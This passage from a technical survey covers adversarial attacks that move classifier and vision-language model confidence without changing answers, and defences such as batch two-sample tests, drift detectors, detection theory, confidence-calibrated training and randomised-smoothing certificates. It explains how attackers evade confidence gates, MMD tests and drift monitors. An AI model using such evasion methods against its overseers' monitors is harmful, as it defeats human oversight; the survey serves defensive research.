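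The random confidence attack comes closest to the exchange described above because it aims at a particular confidence for each image. It draws these targets uniformly between $1/K$ and 1. If the attacker drew them from the clean confidences instead, and the attack reached them, the result would match the shuffled row of the 1,000-image table, and the confidence distribution would not change.

Whether an exchange of confidences succeeds depends mostly on how far the attacker can raise confidence, because the exchange has to raise some confidences as well as lower others. For ResNet-50 images with a confidence of about 0.9, lowering it by ten points took 8.5 queries on average, and raising it took 36.5. For a vision transformer, lowering took 20 queries and raising took 884. On Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, the overconfidence attack raised that transformer's mean confidence only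 from 0.825 to 0.881. An attacker with few queries might therefore complete only part of the exchange.

Recalibrating beforehand with temperature scaling offered almost no protection.

### Whole answers from vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) required every character of the answer to stay the same.

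They attacked four models with 2 to 12 billion parameters: InternVL3.5, Molmo2, LLaVA-OneVision and Gemma 3. The questions came from three benchmarks, GQA, VQAv2 and POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions. For each of the 12 pairs of model and benchmark, they chose 500 questions the model answered correctly and 500 it got wrong.

The attacker had full access to the model and could change each pixel by up to 8/255. PGD moved the confidence score in the harmful direction, while every token of the answer had to score higher than its closest alternative by a fixed margin. Khanmohammadi and colleagues then saved the image in 8-bit form, generated the answer again and discarded the case if any of the answer had changed. They discarded only 41 of 12,000 cases.

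They tested seven confidence measures. The one most like a classifier's confidence is the probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer. Others use either probes (small classifiers trained to predict from the model's internal values whether an answer is right) or the answer's stability when those values change slightly. Two more combine several signals.

#### Results with and without labels

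On clean images, the median AUROC of the seven measures ranged from 0.72 to 0.83 across the 12 combinations. When the attacker knew which answers were right, the median fell to 0.09 or less in every combination, and 83 of the 84 individual AUROCs ended below 0.5. For the answer's own probability, no AUROC was higher than 0.061, so nearly every wrong answer had a higher score than nearly every right one. The attack figures use the most harmful image found for each question, so they describe a worst case.

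The exception was a measure that takes the answer's wording into account, tested on Molmo2 and POPE. It ended at 0.520, too close to 0.5 to distinguish from chance. Khanmohammadi and colleagues explain it by splitting the AUROC into two parts. If $w$ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both answers have the same wording, then

$$\text{AUROC} = w\,A_{\text{same}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{different}},$$

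where the two $A$ terms are the AUROC within each kind of pair. For the exception, this is $0.525 \times 0.567 + 0.475 \times 0.467 = 0.520$. Two identical answers, such as "yes" and "yes", can differ only in their scores. The attack defeats such a pair if it can move both scores into a common range. That was possible for 99.8% of the same-answer pairs with InternVL3.5 on POPE, but for only 36% with Molmo2.

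They also tested an attacker who has no labels and treats low clean confidence as a sign of error, as in the third row of the 1,000-image table. They tested this attack on two of the seven measures, both probes, because only those had separate clean data for defining low confidence. The AUROC was between 0.26 and 0.46 in all 24 cases, so the attack still reversed the ranking, though it was considerably weaker without labels.

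#### What happens to a gate

Khanmohammadi and colleagues set a gate's threshold so that it accepted 10% of wrong answers on clean data, and kept the same threshold during the attack. In the worst combination, InternVL3.5 on POPE, the gate then accepted 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. Accuracy among the accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%, below the 50% that accepting every answer would have given.

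Half of the answers in these tests were wrong by design, which exaggerates the effect. After the results were reweighted to each model's natural error rate, the attacked gate was still worse than no gate in 8 of the 12 combinations. That attack targeted the answer's probability, but the gate used a different measure. When the attack targeted the gate's measure, the gate was worse than no gate in all 12 combinations.

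#### Was the shift visible?

The attack isn't constrained to preserve the distribution of scores over the questions, and PGD pushes each score as far as it can. However, an AUROC near 0 doesn't prove that the distribution changed. If half the answers are right and half are wrong, the attacker could get that AUROC by reassigning the original scores, giving the upper half to the wrong answers and the lower half to the right ones.

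For the worst combination, the accuracy figures imply that the gate accepted roughly 200 of the 1,000 answers before the attack and 500 afterwards, if it really accepted 10% of the wrong answers in this set beforehand. Anyone counting accepted answers would have noticed the increase. The gate accepted more wrong answers and fewer right ones. In ordinary use, where it is more typical for about one answer in ten to be wrong, these two changes would roughly cancel and the gate would accept about as many answers as before.

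The study did hold a different distribution nearly fixed: the probabilities the model gives to every possible next token at each position in the answer. Keeping the answer the same fixes only which token comes first, so the researchers limited how far the attack could move the whole distribution, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. With a limit of 0.2, an average of 62% of the drop in AUROC remained for one of the probes, and AUROC stayed below 0.5 in all 12 combinations. With a limit of 0.05, it stayed below 0.5 in only four, three of them with Gemma 3.

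Gemma 3's probabilities are unusually sensitive. Changing pixels by a single brightness level moves them by 0.11 on average, so a limit of 0.2 allowed the attacker little additional change. Even so, 83% to 93% of the drop remained, which is good evidence that the attack doesn't depend on large, hidden changes in the output probabilities. This doesn't show that a histogram of confidences over many questions would look normal, because the limit applies to each question separately and the probes read the model's internal values.

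#### Longer answers and a second model

Longer answers protected some measures. Answers were typically 77 to 97 tokens long for three models and about 25 for Molmo2. The attack still pushed the AUROC of the answer's probability below 0.5 on all four. The AUROC of the two probes tested fell to between 0.38 and 0.43 on Gemma 3 and Molmo2, but stayed between 0.58 and 0.62 on InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-OneVision. None of the properties examined, including model size, explains the difference.

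They also used a second, independently trained model to predict whether each answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.66 on clean images and 0.57 on images attacked without access to it. The second model stopped helping once the attacker had access to it. Its AUROC fell to 0.48 when the attacker could query its scores and to 0.29 when the attacker had its gradients.

The main attack requires the answering model's gradients and a separate computation for each image, and it doesn't transfer between models. Strong JPEG compression removed between a quarter and two thirds of the range over which the attacker could move the scores. The attack's changes to an image are about as noticeable as cropping it by two pixels and resizing it, and a careful viewer could spot some of them. The study didn't test methods that compare a model's answers to the same question asked several times.

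### Changing a network's connections

A graph neural network classifies each member of a network, such as a bank account linked to others by payments, using that member's features and those of its neighbours. In *The Confidence Trap*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked such classifiers by adding or removing a member's links to change the classifier's confidence about that member. They describe a fraudster who makes a few payments to ordinary customers, so that the classifier still answers "fraud" but its confidence falls from 99% to 60%, too low for an automatic block.

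An attacker can't change a link slightly, as they could a pixel, because a link is either present or absent, and adding or removing just one can change the answer. The attack therefore ranks possible changes by how much they would lower confidence and penalizes those likely to change the answer. If the answer changes anyway, the next step tries to restore it. The attack also explores several promising sets of changes at once instead of committing to the best single change at each step.

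In a test on 100 targets, the attack succeeded every time and lowered confidence by 0.364 on average. A simpler gradient attack succeeded 76 times and lowered confidence by 0.285. Changing links at random lowered it by 0.237, so a large part of the drop did not depend on which links were changed.

A fall of 0.364 in mean confidence would be obvious in a histogram of the attacked accounts. But the attacker chooses targets one by one, and attacking 1% of all accounts would lower mean confidence over the whole network by only about 0.004. An attacker who cares about a few inputs doesn't need to match the distribution, because the unattacked inputs hide the change.

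The reported ECE values are lower than the fall in confidence would suggest. On PubMed, a network of medical papers, the ECE after temperature scaling rose from about 0.055 to 0.135. If a calibrated classifier's mean confidence falls by 0.36 while its accuracy stays the same, its ECE as defined here must be about 0.36. The paper's proofs use a class-wise ECE, which averages the gaps over all classes, and this may explain the difference.

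Dang and colleagues also claim to prove that more accurate classifiers are more vulnerable. For an ideal underconfidence attack this is true, because every confidence falls to $1/K$ and the ECE is $A - 1/K$. For an ideal overconfidence attack they give

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{(K-2)A+1}{K},$$

which can't be right. A classifier that is always correct and always has confidence 1 is perfectly calibrated, but the formula gives it an ECE of $1-1/K$. Under the definition used here, the ECE is $1-A$, so overconfidence attacks do less damage to more accurate classifiers. *Calibration Attacks* says the same.

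### Confidence stated in words

A user who can't see a language model's probabilities can ask it to include a confidence level with its answer, for example "B, 80%". In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) reduced the average stated confidence by up to 30% using typos, synonyms, small changes in word order and strings of added words.

These attacks aren't prediction-preserving, because they didn't require the answer to stay the same. It often changed, and in some settings it changed far more than the confidence did. On medical multiple-choice questions, with instructions to reason step by step, typos lowered the average stated confidence of Llama 3 8B from 89.1% to 84.3%. They changed 98% of the answers that had been right but lowered stated confidence on only 23% of the questions. For GPT-3.5 in the same setting, word-level edits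 lowered the average from 96.6% to 94.8% and changed 24% of the right answers.

These results look more like a crude confidence-matched attack, although Obadinma and Zhu were trying to lower confidence. Llama's average stated confidence fell by five points while nearly every right answer changed, so it would have been a poor guide to the model's accuracy. The averages don't show whether the full distribution stayed the same, and both models are several generations old.

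## Looking for the attack in signals other than confidence

An attack that preserves the confidence distribution can still be detectable through other signals. If the labelling rule hasn't changed, a change in accuracy means the distribution of images has changed. Under a fixed rule, each image has a fixed chance of being classified correctly, and accuracy is the average of that chance over the images. A fall from 90% to 18% therefore requires a total variation distance of at least 0.72 between the distributions of clean and attacked images. Someone who knew both distributions exactly could test a single image with a detection rate at least 72 percentage points above the false-alarm rate.

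Nobody knows these distributions, so defenders look for a measurable quantity in which the difference shows up and which the attacker hasn't matched.

### Projection Norm

The Projection Norm, proposed in 2022 by Yu and colleagues, uses the classifier's answers but ignores its confidence. It has three steps:

1. The classifier labels the new inputs with its own predictions, called pseudo-labels.
2. Engineers take a fresh copy of the pre-trained network from which they built the classifier, and train it on the new inputs and pseudo-labels.
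3. They measure the Euclidean distance between the parameters of this network and those of a reference network, which they trained in the same way on an equal number of original training inputs.

A larger distance predicts a higher error rate, and a regression fitted to data with known corruptions estimates the error rate from the distance. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the distance explained 97% of the variation in error, averaged over three networks, compared with 94% for ATC and 92% for average confidence.

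#### The linear example

Yu and colleagues explain the idea with linear models that have more weights than training examples. In a small version of their example, the correct answer is the sum of two features, $x_1 + x_2$, but $x_2$ is 0 throughout the training data. The smallest weights that fit these data are $(1, 0)$, so the model ignores $x_2$. It outputs 1 for both $(1, 0)$ and $(1, -3)$, but the correct answers are 1 and $-2$, so a method that reads only outputs can't distinguish the correct prediction from the wrong one.

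Retraining can distinguish the inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(1, -3)$, even though a linear model with weights $(1, 0)$ outputs 1 for both. The smallest weights that output 1 for $(1, 0)$ are the original weights, so the distance between the original and retrained weights is 0. For $(1, -3)$, the smallest weights that output 1 are $(0.1, -0.3)$, at a distance of about 0.95 from the original weights.

In general, let $\theta_\star$ be the true weights, $P$ the projection onto the directions in which the training inputs vary, and $\tilde X$ the matrix of $m$ new inputs. The model learns $P\theta_\star$, so that

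$$\text{outputs} = \tilde X P\theta_\star, \qquad \text{loss} = \frac{1}{m}\bigl\lVert \tilde X (I-P)\,\theta_\star \bigr\rVert_2^2 .$$

The loss depends only on the part of $\theta_\star$ that the model missed, and that part doesn't affect the model's outputs. In a simulation with 1,500 features, 500 of which varied only in the new data, making those 500 vary more raised the error rate but didn't affect average confidence. The linear version of the Projection Norm rose with the error.

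The example works only if there are too few new inputs to determine the weights. If the new data contain both $(1, -3)$ and $(1, 2)$, the only weights that output 1 for both are $(1, 0)$, so the distance is 0 even though the model is wrong on both. The Projection Norm can therefore detect errors that can't be seen in the outputs, but it isn't guaranteed to.

#### The stress test

Yu and colleagues also tested the measure on adversarial examples. They ran 20 steps of PGD on every CIFAR-10 test image and predicted the error rate with regressions fitted to ordinary corruptions. The table gives the results in percent and the attack budgets in brightness levels. It uses the entropy version of ATC, and the next subsection explains model disagreement.

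| Budget | True error | Average confidence | ATC | Model disagreement | Projection Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 0.25 | 31.4 | 19.3 | 14.6 | 16.0 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 67.0 | 17.4 | 12.0 | 23.0 | 22.5 |
| 1 | 96.0 | −0.3 | 1.3 | 18.4 | 31.8 |
| 2.5 | 99.9 | −6.4 | −2.4 | −3.4 | 25.1 |

At the largest budget, 8 levels, the true error was 100%. The Projection Norm predicted an error of 28.1%, average confidence predicted −6.5%, and ATC predicted −2.4%. The last two predictions are negative because PGD made the network more confident than it was on clean images, and the regression line continues below zero.

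The Projection Norm estimated accuracy badly, never predicting an error rate above 32%. It would have been more useful as an alarm, because at budgets of half a level or more it predicted an error rate at least four times the 5.2% it predicted for clean images. At a quarter of a level it was the least accurate method, although an ordinary image file can't store so small a change.

This attack was designed only to cause errors, not to evade the Projection Norm, and it raised confidence instead of matching it. A confidence-matched attack shouldn't defeat the Projection Norm directly, because the measure doesn't use confidence, but its smaller perturbations might move the retrained weights less. To evade the measure deliberately, an attacker would have to anticipate how training on the whole batch changes the network, which is harder than controlling the confidence on each image. Yu and colleagues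 didn't test either kind of attack.

The measure also needs many inputs. On CIFAR-100, the share of variation it explained fell from 94% with 1,000 inputs to 47% with 100. It can also raise false alarms, because it responds to harmless differences. When only the mix of classes changed, it typically overestimated the error.

### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to train two classifiers separately on the same data and count how often their answers differ on new inputs. If they disagree on 20% of the inputs, at least one is wrong on each of those inputs, so their error rates add up to at least 20%. But if they always agree, their shared error rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

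In the stress test, the error predicted from disagreement peaked at 24.6% at a budget of 0.75 levels, then fell below zero at larger budgets. The two classifiers therefore disagreed less on strongly attacked images than on clean ones. The attack probably transferred, meaning that the same perturbation led both classifiers to the same wrong answer.

A second classifier with a different architecture might help more, because Kaya and colleagues' statistical indistinguishability attack transferred less well between architectures. An attacker with access to both classifiers could still add the second one to the attack's objective.

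### Comparing sets of hidden features

A two-sample test asks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. The defender keeps a reference set of clean inputs and compares each new batch with it. Many such tests use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance that Kaya and colleagues' attack keeps small. It relies on a similarity function $k$, called a kernel. A common choice is close to 1 for similar inputs and close to 0 for very different ones. With clean inputs $x, x'$ and new inputs $y, y'$,

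$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the MMD is 0. With a suitable kernel, any difference between the distributions makes the MMD positive.

The MMD also varies by chance, so the defender needs a threshold. A permutation test provides one by pooling the two sets, then repeatedly splitting the pool at random into two new sets and recalculating the MMD. The alarm goes off if the original value is higher than 95% of the recalculated ones, which limits false alarms on clean batches to about 5%.

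#### From pixels to features

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, applied this test directly to the inputs and found that 50 adversarial examples were often enough to trigger it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, repeated the test with their own, stronger attack. The test failed to detect the attack in sets of 100 handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10 it failed even with all 10,000 test images.

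In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) attribute this failure mainly to an untuned kernel that compared raw pixels. Their test, SAMMD, also compares activations from the last hidden layer, where clean and attacked images differ more clearly. It tunes its kernel on part of the batch being tested, so an attacker can't know the final kernel in advance.

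Gao and colleagues then attacked the classifier and a fixed version of the kernel together. Only 61% of the resulting images fooled the classifier, compared with 100% for an ordinary attack, and SAMMD still detected them. Gao and colleagues concluded that evading the test weakens the attack. But Kaya and colleagues' attack later evaded SAMMD and still nearly always fooled the classifier, so most of the drop in success rate came from the particular attack Gao and colleagues had used.

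Other two-sample tests have the same weakness. *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2022) attacked six of them and an ensemble on five data sets, and all lost much of their ability to detect differences. It also proposes a hardened version of the MMD test.

#### Spread and stability

The newest of these tests is USAD, from Zhou and colleagues, whose results against plain PGD and an adapted attack appeared earlier. It replaces the MMD between features with two other statistics. The first, variance discrepancy, compares how widely features are spread in the two sets. For the second, perturbation-based covariance discrepancy, the test adds random noise to each image 200 times, records how the image's features vary together, and compares these patterns between the sets. USAD then combines the two statistics, allowing for the correlation between them.

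The table shows how often each version flagged a fully attacked batch at a budget of 4/255. In the adapted attacks, PGD also optimized for a lower value of the relevant statistic.

| Statistic | 10 inputs, plain PGD | 10 inputs, adapted | 50 inputs, plain PGD | 50 inputs, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of features | 100% | 19% | 100% | 61% |
| Response to noise | 49% | 39% | 100% | 91% |
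| Both (USAD) | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |

Spread was the more sensitive statistic against plain PGD, but it was also much easier for an attacker who knows about the test to suppress. This tradeoff matters most when the attacker alters only some of the inputs. When 20% of the images in a batch of 50 were attacked, spread alone flagged 78% of batches, more than twice as many as USAD.

Larger batches help less than one might hope when attacked inputs are rare. Zhou and colleagues tested USAD against plain PGD at 8/255:

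| Share of inputs attacked | Batches of 50 flagged | Batches of 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 11% |

The reference set stayed at 100 images throughout, which probably limited the benefit of larger batches. An attack on 5% of the inputs would lower accuracy from 90% to about 85.5%, and USAD would miss most batches even with 1,000 images each.

The two statistics can also raise an alarm when there is no attack. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of ordinary photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10, they did so on 8% and 10% of batches instead of the intended 5%. With thresholds high enough that only 1% of these batches triggered an alarm, they still detected plain PGD more than 99% of the time. Zhou and colleagues didn't repeat this check with the adapted attack.

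*One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) describes a defence that uses a tuned MMD test to find attacked batches, then tries to repair them with a denoiser instead of discarding them. The denoiser is trained to reduce both the MMD between attacked and clean images and the classifier's errors.

### Drift detection and its blind spots

Engineers often monitor a deployed system's input stream for drift, meaning any change in the distribution over time. Most drift detectors compare a window of recent data with a window of reference data. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, worked out which changes such a detector can't find even with unlimited data and a perfect measure of distance.

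Let $f(t)$ be the share of attacked inputs at time $t$. A detector that compares two adjacent sliding windows of length $l$ misses the attack if and only if $f(t) = f(t+l)$ at every time. For example, if the attacker alters the first 20 of every 100 inputs, every window of 100 contains exactly 20 attacked inputs, so a detector with $l = 100$ misses the attack. The table gives the rule for three common detector designs.

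| Windows compared | What the detector misses |
|---|---|
| Two adjacent sliding windows | Patterns that repeat once per window length |
| A fixed reference and a sliding window | Patterns that repeat once per window length after the reference ends, with the same average as the reference |
| A growing reference and a sliding window | Any pattern within the initial reference, followed by a constant share equal to its average |

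Hinder and colleagues checked this on artificial streams of 1,000 points with an MMD test. On a periodic stream, the lowest p-value from comparing adjacent windows was between 0.27 and 0.39 in the middle 80% of runs, far above any usual alarm threshold. Using a growing reference detected the change in the same stream, with p-values that rounded to 0. The theory correctly predicted all but one of the cases they tried.

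An attacker can exploit these blind spots only under narrow conditions. With a fixed reference, the average share of attacked inputs must be the same afterwards as in the reference. If the reference is clean, that share is 0 and the attacker can't alter anything, so the attacker has to be active while engineers collect the reference data. Comparing adjacent windows involves no clean reference, but an attack that starts partway through the stream is itself a change. The attacker would therefore need to begin before the monitoring does, or increase the share too slowly for a test on limited data to detect.

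Combining detectors also helps, because a change stays hidden only if every detector misses it. Sliding windows of 100 and 150 inputs together still miss patterns that repeat every 50 inputs. With windows of 100 and 101, a change goes unnoticed on a long stream only if it affects a constant share of the inputs.

Hinder and colleagues also discuss detectors with imperfect distance measures. For instance, a detector that tests each feature separately misses changes in how the features are correlated. Similarly, a detector that uses only confidences misses a confidence-matched attack, whatever windows the engineers choose.

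### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detection and correct classification are equivalent up to computing time and a factor of two in the perturbation budget. This holds even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong.

A detector here is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on an image at budget $\varepsilon$ if it classifies the clean image correctly and, for every perturbed version within $\varepsilon$, either gives the right answer or rejects it. Tramèr turns such a detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at $\varepsilon/2$:

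1. Run the detector on the input, and return its answer if it gives one.
2. If it rejects the input, search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ for one that it accepts, and return its answer for that image.

Suppose an attacker has moved an image by at most $\varepsilon/2$. The search can always find an accepted image, because the clean image is within range and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the attacked image, and so within $\varepsilon$ of the clean one. The detector is robust at that distance, so an accepted image must get the right label.

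The classifier is inefficient because it must search all the possible perturbations for an image that the detector accepts. The detector is usually a neural network, so this search is a non-convex optimisation problem with no known efficient solution. But the construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits today's robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. If so, an unlimited search is unlikely to explain a large jump in robustness.

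The converse also holds. A classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector, robust at $\varepsilon$, that rejects any input with a differently classified neighbour within $\varepsilon/2$. This detector may reject many clean images, so its accuracy on them can be as low as the classifier's accuracy under attack.

#### A check on published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims made for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claim implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector's results on CIFAR-10, for example, implied 75% accuracy at a budget where the best existing classifier reached 30%. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks that didn't target the detector.

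A claim can pass this check and still be false. Roth and colleagues' noise test was one of the two detectors whose claims were plausible by this standard. The claim was at least 66% at 8/255, and robust classifiers already reached 79% at half that budget. The logit attacks described earlier still defeated the test.

### Does seeing a whole batch help?

Yu and colleagues suggest that attacks may be easier to detect in their setting because the defender sees a whole distribution instead of a single point. Tramèr's definitions apply to one input at a time.

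An experiment by Zhou and colleagues supports this suggestion. They adapted Carlini and Wagner's attack to a recent detector that examines single images and, with the other settings unchanged, to their own batch tests. The single-image detector caught none of the attacked images. USAD flagged 45% of batches of 50 images, and the noise statistic alone flagged 42%. Weak evidence from many images can therefore be combined to detect an attack, but both tests missed more than half of the batches, and a stronger attack might evade them more often.

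The reduction still applies to batches, because its proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality and so can treat a batch as one large input. Suppose a monitor accepts a clean batch but raises an alarm whenever changes of at most $\varepsilon$ per image make more than 25% of the classifier's answers wrong. If an attacker changes each image by at most $\varepsilon/2$, the defender can search within $\varepsilon/2$ of the attacked batch for one that the monitor accepts. At least one exists, because the clean batch is in that range. Any batch the search finds is within $\varepsilon$ of the clean one, so at least 75% of the classifier's answers on it are correct, and the defender can use those answers to label the attacked batch.

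In this argument, a batch monitor's main advantage is that it can tolerate some damage. A monitor that reliably caught every attack at 8/255 that pushed the error rate above 25% would imply about 75% accuracy at 4/255, which is below the 79% that classifiers had already reached in Tramèr's comparison. A monitor that caught every attack that pushed the error rate above 5% would imply a breakthrough in classification. USAD's results don't suggest such a breakthrough, since it missed most batches in which a fifth of the images were attacked.

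Monitoring batches also has practical drawbacks. The system may act on the classifier's answers before the batch is complete, and as Grosse and colleagues point out, the test can't identify which inputs the attacker changed. Zhou and colleagues show how to rank the inputs by their contribution to the alarm, but their guarantee on false alarms covers only the batch as a whole. Such a test is unlikely to detect an attacker who needs only one fraudulent payment to get through among thousands of genuine ones.

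## Training and certificates that limit how far confidence can be moved

Engineers can try to build a classifier whose answers and confidences barely change under any perturbation within the budget, instead of trying to detect attacked inputs. They can train it on attacked inputs, or change how it computes its outputs so that they can prove a limit on how far those outputs can move.

### Adversarial training

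Adversarial training attacks the network throughout its training. For each batch of images, PGD searches for the perturbations that raise the loss most, and the training step then adjusts the network's weights $w$ to lower the loss on the perturbed images:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\bigl(f(x+\delta;w),\,y\bigr)\Bigr].$$

This leaves fewer images on which a confidence-matched attack can succeed, but it doesn't control the confidence of the wrong answers that remain.

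Adversarial training limits attacks that change only the confidence. Emde and colleagues ran four such attacks on ImageNet networks at a budget of 2/255. The most harmful attack raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 0.037 to 0.472. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the ECE rose only from 0.090 to 0.135.

The protection can end abruptly beyond the training budget. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) trained a network on handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Its error rate under attack was 1.7% at that budget and 100% at 0.4. They suggest this happens because adversarial training requires high confidence everywhere within the budget, and a network can't sensibly extend that confidence beyond it.

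### Teaching low confidence on attacked inputs

Their alternative, confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), teaches the network to be unsure about attacked images, so that a confidence gate can reject them. During training, PGD looks for the perturbation that gives some wrong class the highest confidence. The network then learns to output a blend of the right answer and a uniform distribution over the $K$ classes:

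$$\text{target} = \lambda\cdot\text{(true label)} + (1-\lambda)\cdot\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \Bigl(1-\min\bigl(1,\tfrac{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty}{\varepsilon}\bigr)\Bigr)^{10}.$$

The target confidence falls quickly as the perturbation grows. With ten classes, it is 1 for a clean image, 0.41 at a tenth of the perturbation budget, and 0.10 at half the budget. Half of each batch is clean images, so the network still learns to classify those confidently.

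If this worked perfectly, a confidence-matched attack would be impossible, because every wrong answer the attacker could produce would have a confidence near $1/K$. Suppose the attacker changed 80% of the answers in the 1,000-image example and the confidence of those answers fell to 10%. Mean confidence would drop from 90% to 26%, fairly close to the true accuracy of 18%.

Stutz and colleagues set the gate's threshold so that it accepted 99% of correctly classified clean images, and attacked each network with seven methods and many restarts. An image counted as an error if any attack produced a wrong answer that the gate accepted. The table gives errors as a percentage of the images for which the gate accepted at least one version. For both trained networks, the perturbations used in training were up to 0.03 per pixel.

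| Data and training | Clean error, no gate | Attacked, 0.03 per pixel | Attacked, 0.06 per pixel | Attacked, Euclidean length 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, ordinary | 3.6 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| House numbers, adversarial | 3.4 | 56.0 | 88.4 | 99.4 |
| House numbers, CCAT | 2.9 | 39.1 | 53.1 | 29.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 16.6 | 62.7 | 93.7 | 98.4 |
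| CIFAR-10, CCAT | 10.1 | 68.4 | 92.4 | 52.2 |

CCAT carried over better to kinds of perturbation that the network hadn't seen. But on CIFAR-10, most images still had a confident wrong answer within the training budget, and plain adversarial training did slightly better there. These error rates probably overstate how often a confidence-matched attack, which has to keep each image's own confidence, would succeed. An attack only has to reach the threshold (about 0.6 for the house numbers) to pass the gate, and nearly all correctly classified clean images have higher confidence than that.

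The attacks may have missed some wrong answers. The best single attack on the CCAT network for house numbers produced an error rate of 23.6%, and combining all attacks and restarts raised this to 39.1%. For the adversarially trained network, the rate rose only from 52.1% to 56.0%. Since the additional attacks and restarts found many more errors in the CCAT network, a longer search might find still more.

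CCAT also makes it easier to lower confidence in right answers. An attacker who only wants the gate to reject everything can exploit this.

### How smoothing bounds confidence

Tests like these can show only that the attacks tried so far have failed. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a given budget can succeed. Emde and colleagues use randomised smoothing, which replaces the classifier's output for an image with its average output over many noisy copies. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that this method works with any classifier without modification.

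The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each colour value. If two images are close together, their noisy copies largely overlap, so the two averages can't differ much, however erratic the original network is. Let $z$ be the smoothed confidence in the predicted class and $\Phi$ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the attacker moves the image by a Euclidean distance of at most $R$, the smoothed probability of that class stays between

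$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(z)-\frac{R}{\sigma}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(z)+\frac{R}{\sigma}\right).$$

The same formula limits how much the probability of any other class can rise. The predicted class remains the most probable as long as its probability is above 1/2, which holds for every $R$ below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(z)$.

To change the answer and keep the confidence at $z$, an attacker has to move the input at least twice as far. The originally predicted class's probability must fall from $z$ to $1-z$ or lower, which takes a distance of at least $2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(z)$. The table applies these formulas to the three confidence levels of the 1,000-image example, with $\sigma = 0.5$.

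| Confidence | Range at $R=0.25$ | Distance needed to change the answer | Distance needed to change it at the same confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 to 0.98 | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 to 0.94 | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

These figures assume exact averages. In practice, engineers estimate the averages from random samples and widen the bounds to allow for sampling error. Emde and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with at most a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. They also got narrower ranges with a more elaborate bound that uses the spread of the noisy copies' confidences.

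### From single images to a worst-case calibration error

Confidence bounds for single images don't directly limit the calibration error of a whole set. Emde and colleagues derive such a limit by assuming that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction and that each confidence has a known lower bound $l_n$ and upper bound $u_n$. They therefore include only the images whose predictions they can certify at that budget.

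#### The Brier score

The worst case for the Brier score has a simple formula. Since the answers can't change, an attacker does the most damage by lowering every right answer to its lower bound and raising every wrong one to its upper bound:

$$\text{Brier}_{\max} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl[c_n(1-l_n)^2 + (1-c_n)\,u_n^2\bigr],$$

where $c_n$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the 1,000-image example with $R = 0.25$, the certificate covers the 900 images at the two higher levels, and their Brier score can rise from 0.056 to at most 0.079.

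In Emde and colleagues' experiments, a budget of 0.25 roughly doubled the worst-case Brier score of lightly smoothed networks. The score of heavily smoothed networks rose by less than half, but it started out worse.

#### The expected calibration error

The ECE is harder to bound than the Brier score, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Suppose a bin contains one right and one wrong answer, and an attacker can set each confidence anywhere from 0.81 to 0.86. The Brier score is worst when the right answer has confidence 0.81 and the wrong one 0.86. Mean confidence is then 0.835 and accuracy is 0.5, a gap of 0.335. Setting both confidences to 0.86 increases the gap to 0.36.

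The attacker can also move predictions from one bin to another, which changes the ones they cancel against. Emde and colleagues therefore treat the choice of bins as part of the problem. Let $a_{n,m}$ be 1 if prediction $n$ goes into bin $m$ and 0 otherwise, and let $z_{n,m}$ be the confidence it would have there. The worst case is

$$\max_{a,\,z}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Bigl|\sum_{n=1}^{N} a_{n,m}\,(c_n - z_{n,m})\Bigr|.$$

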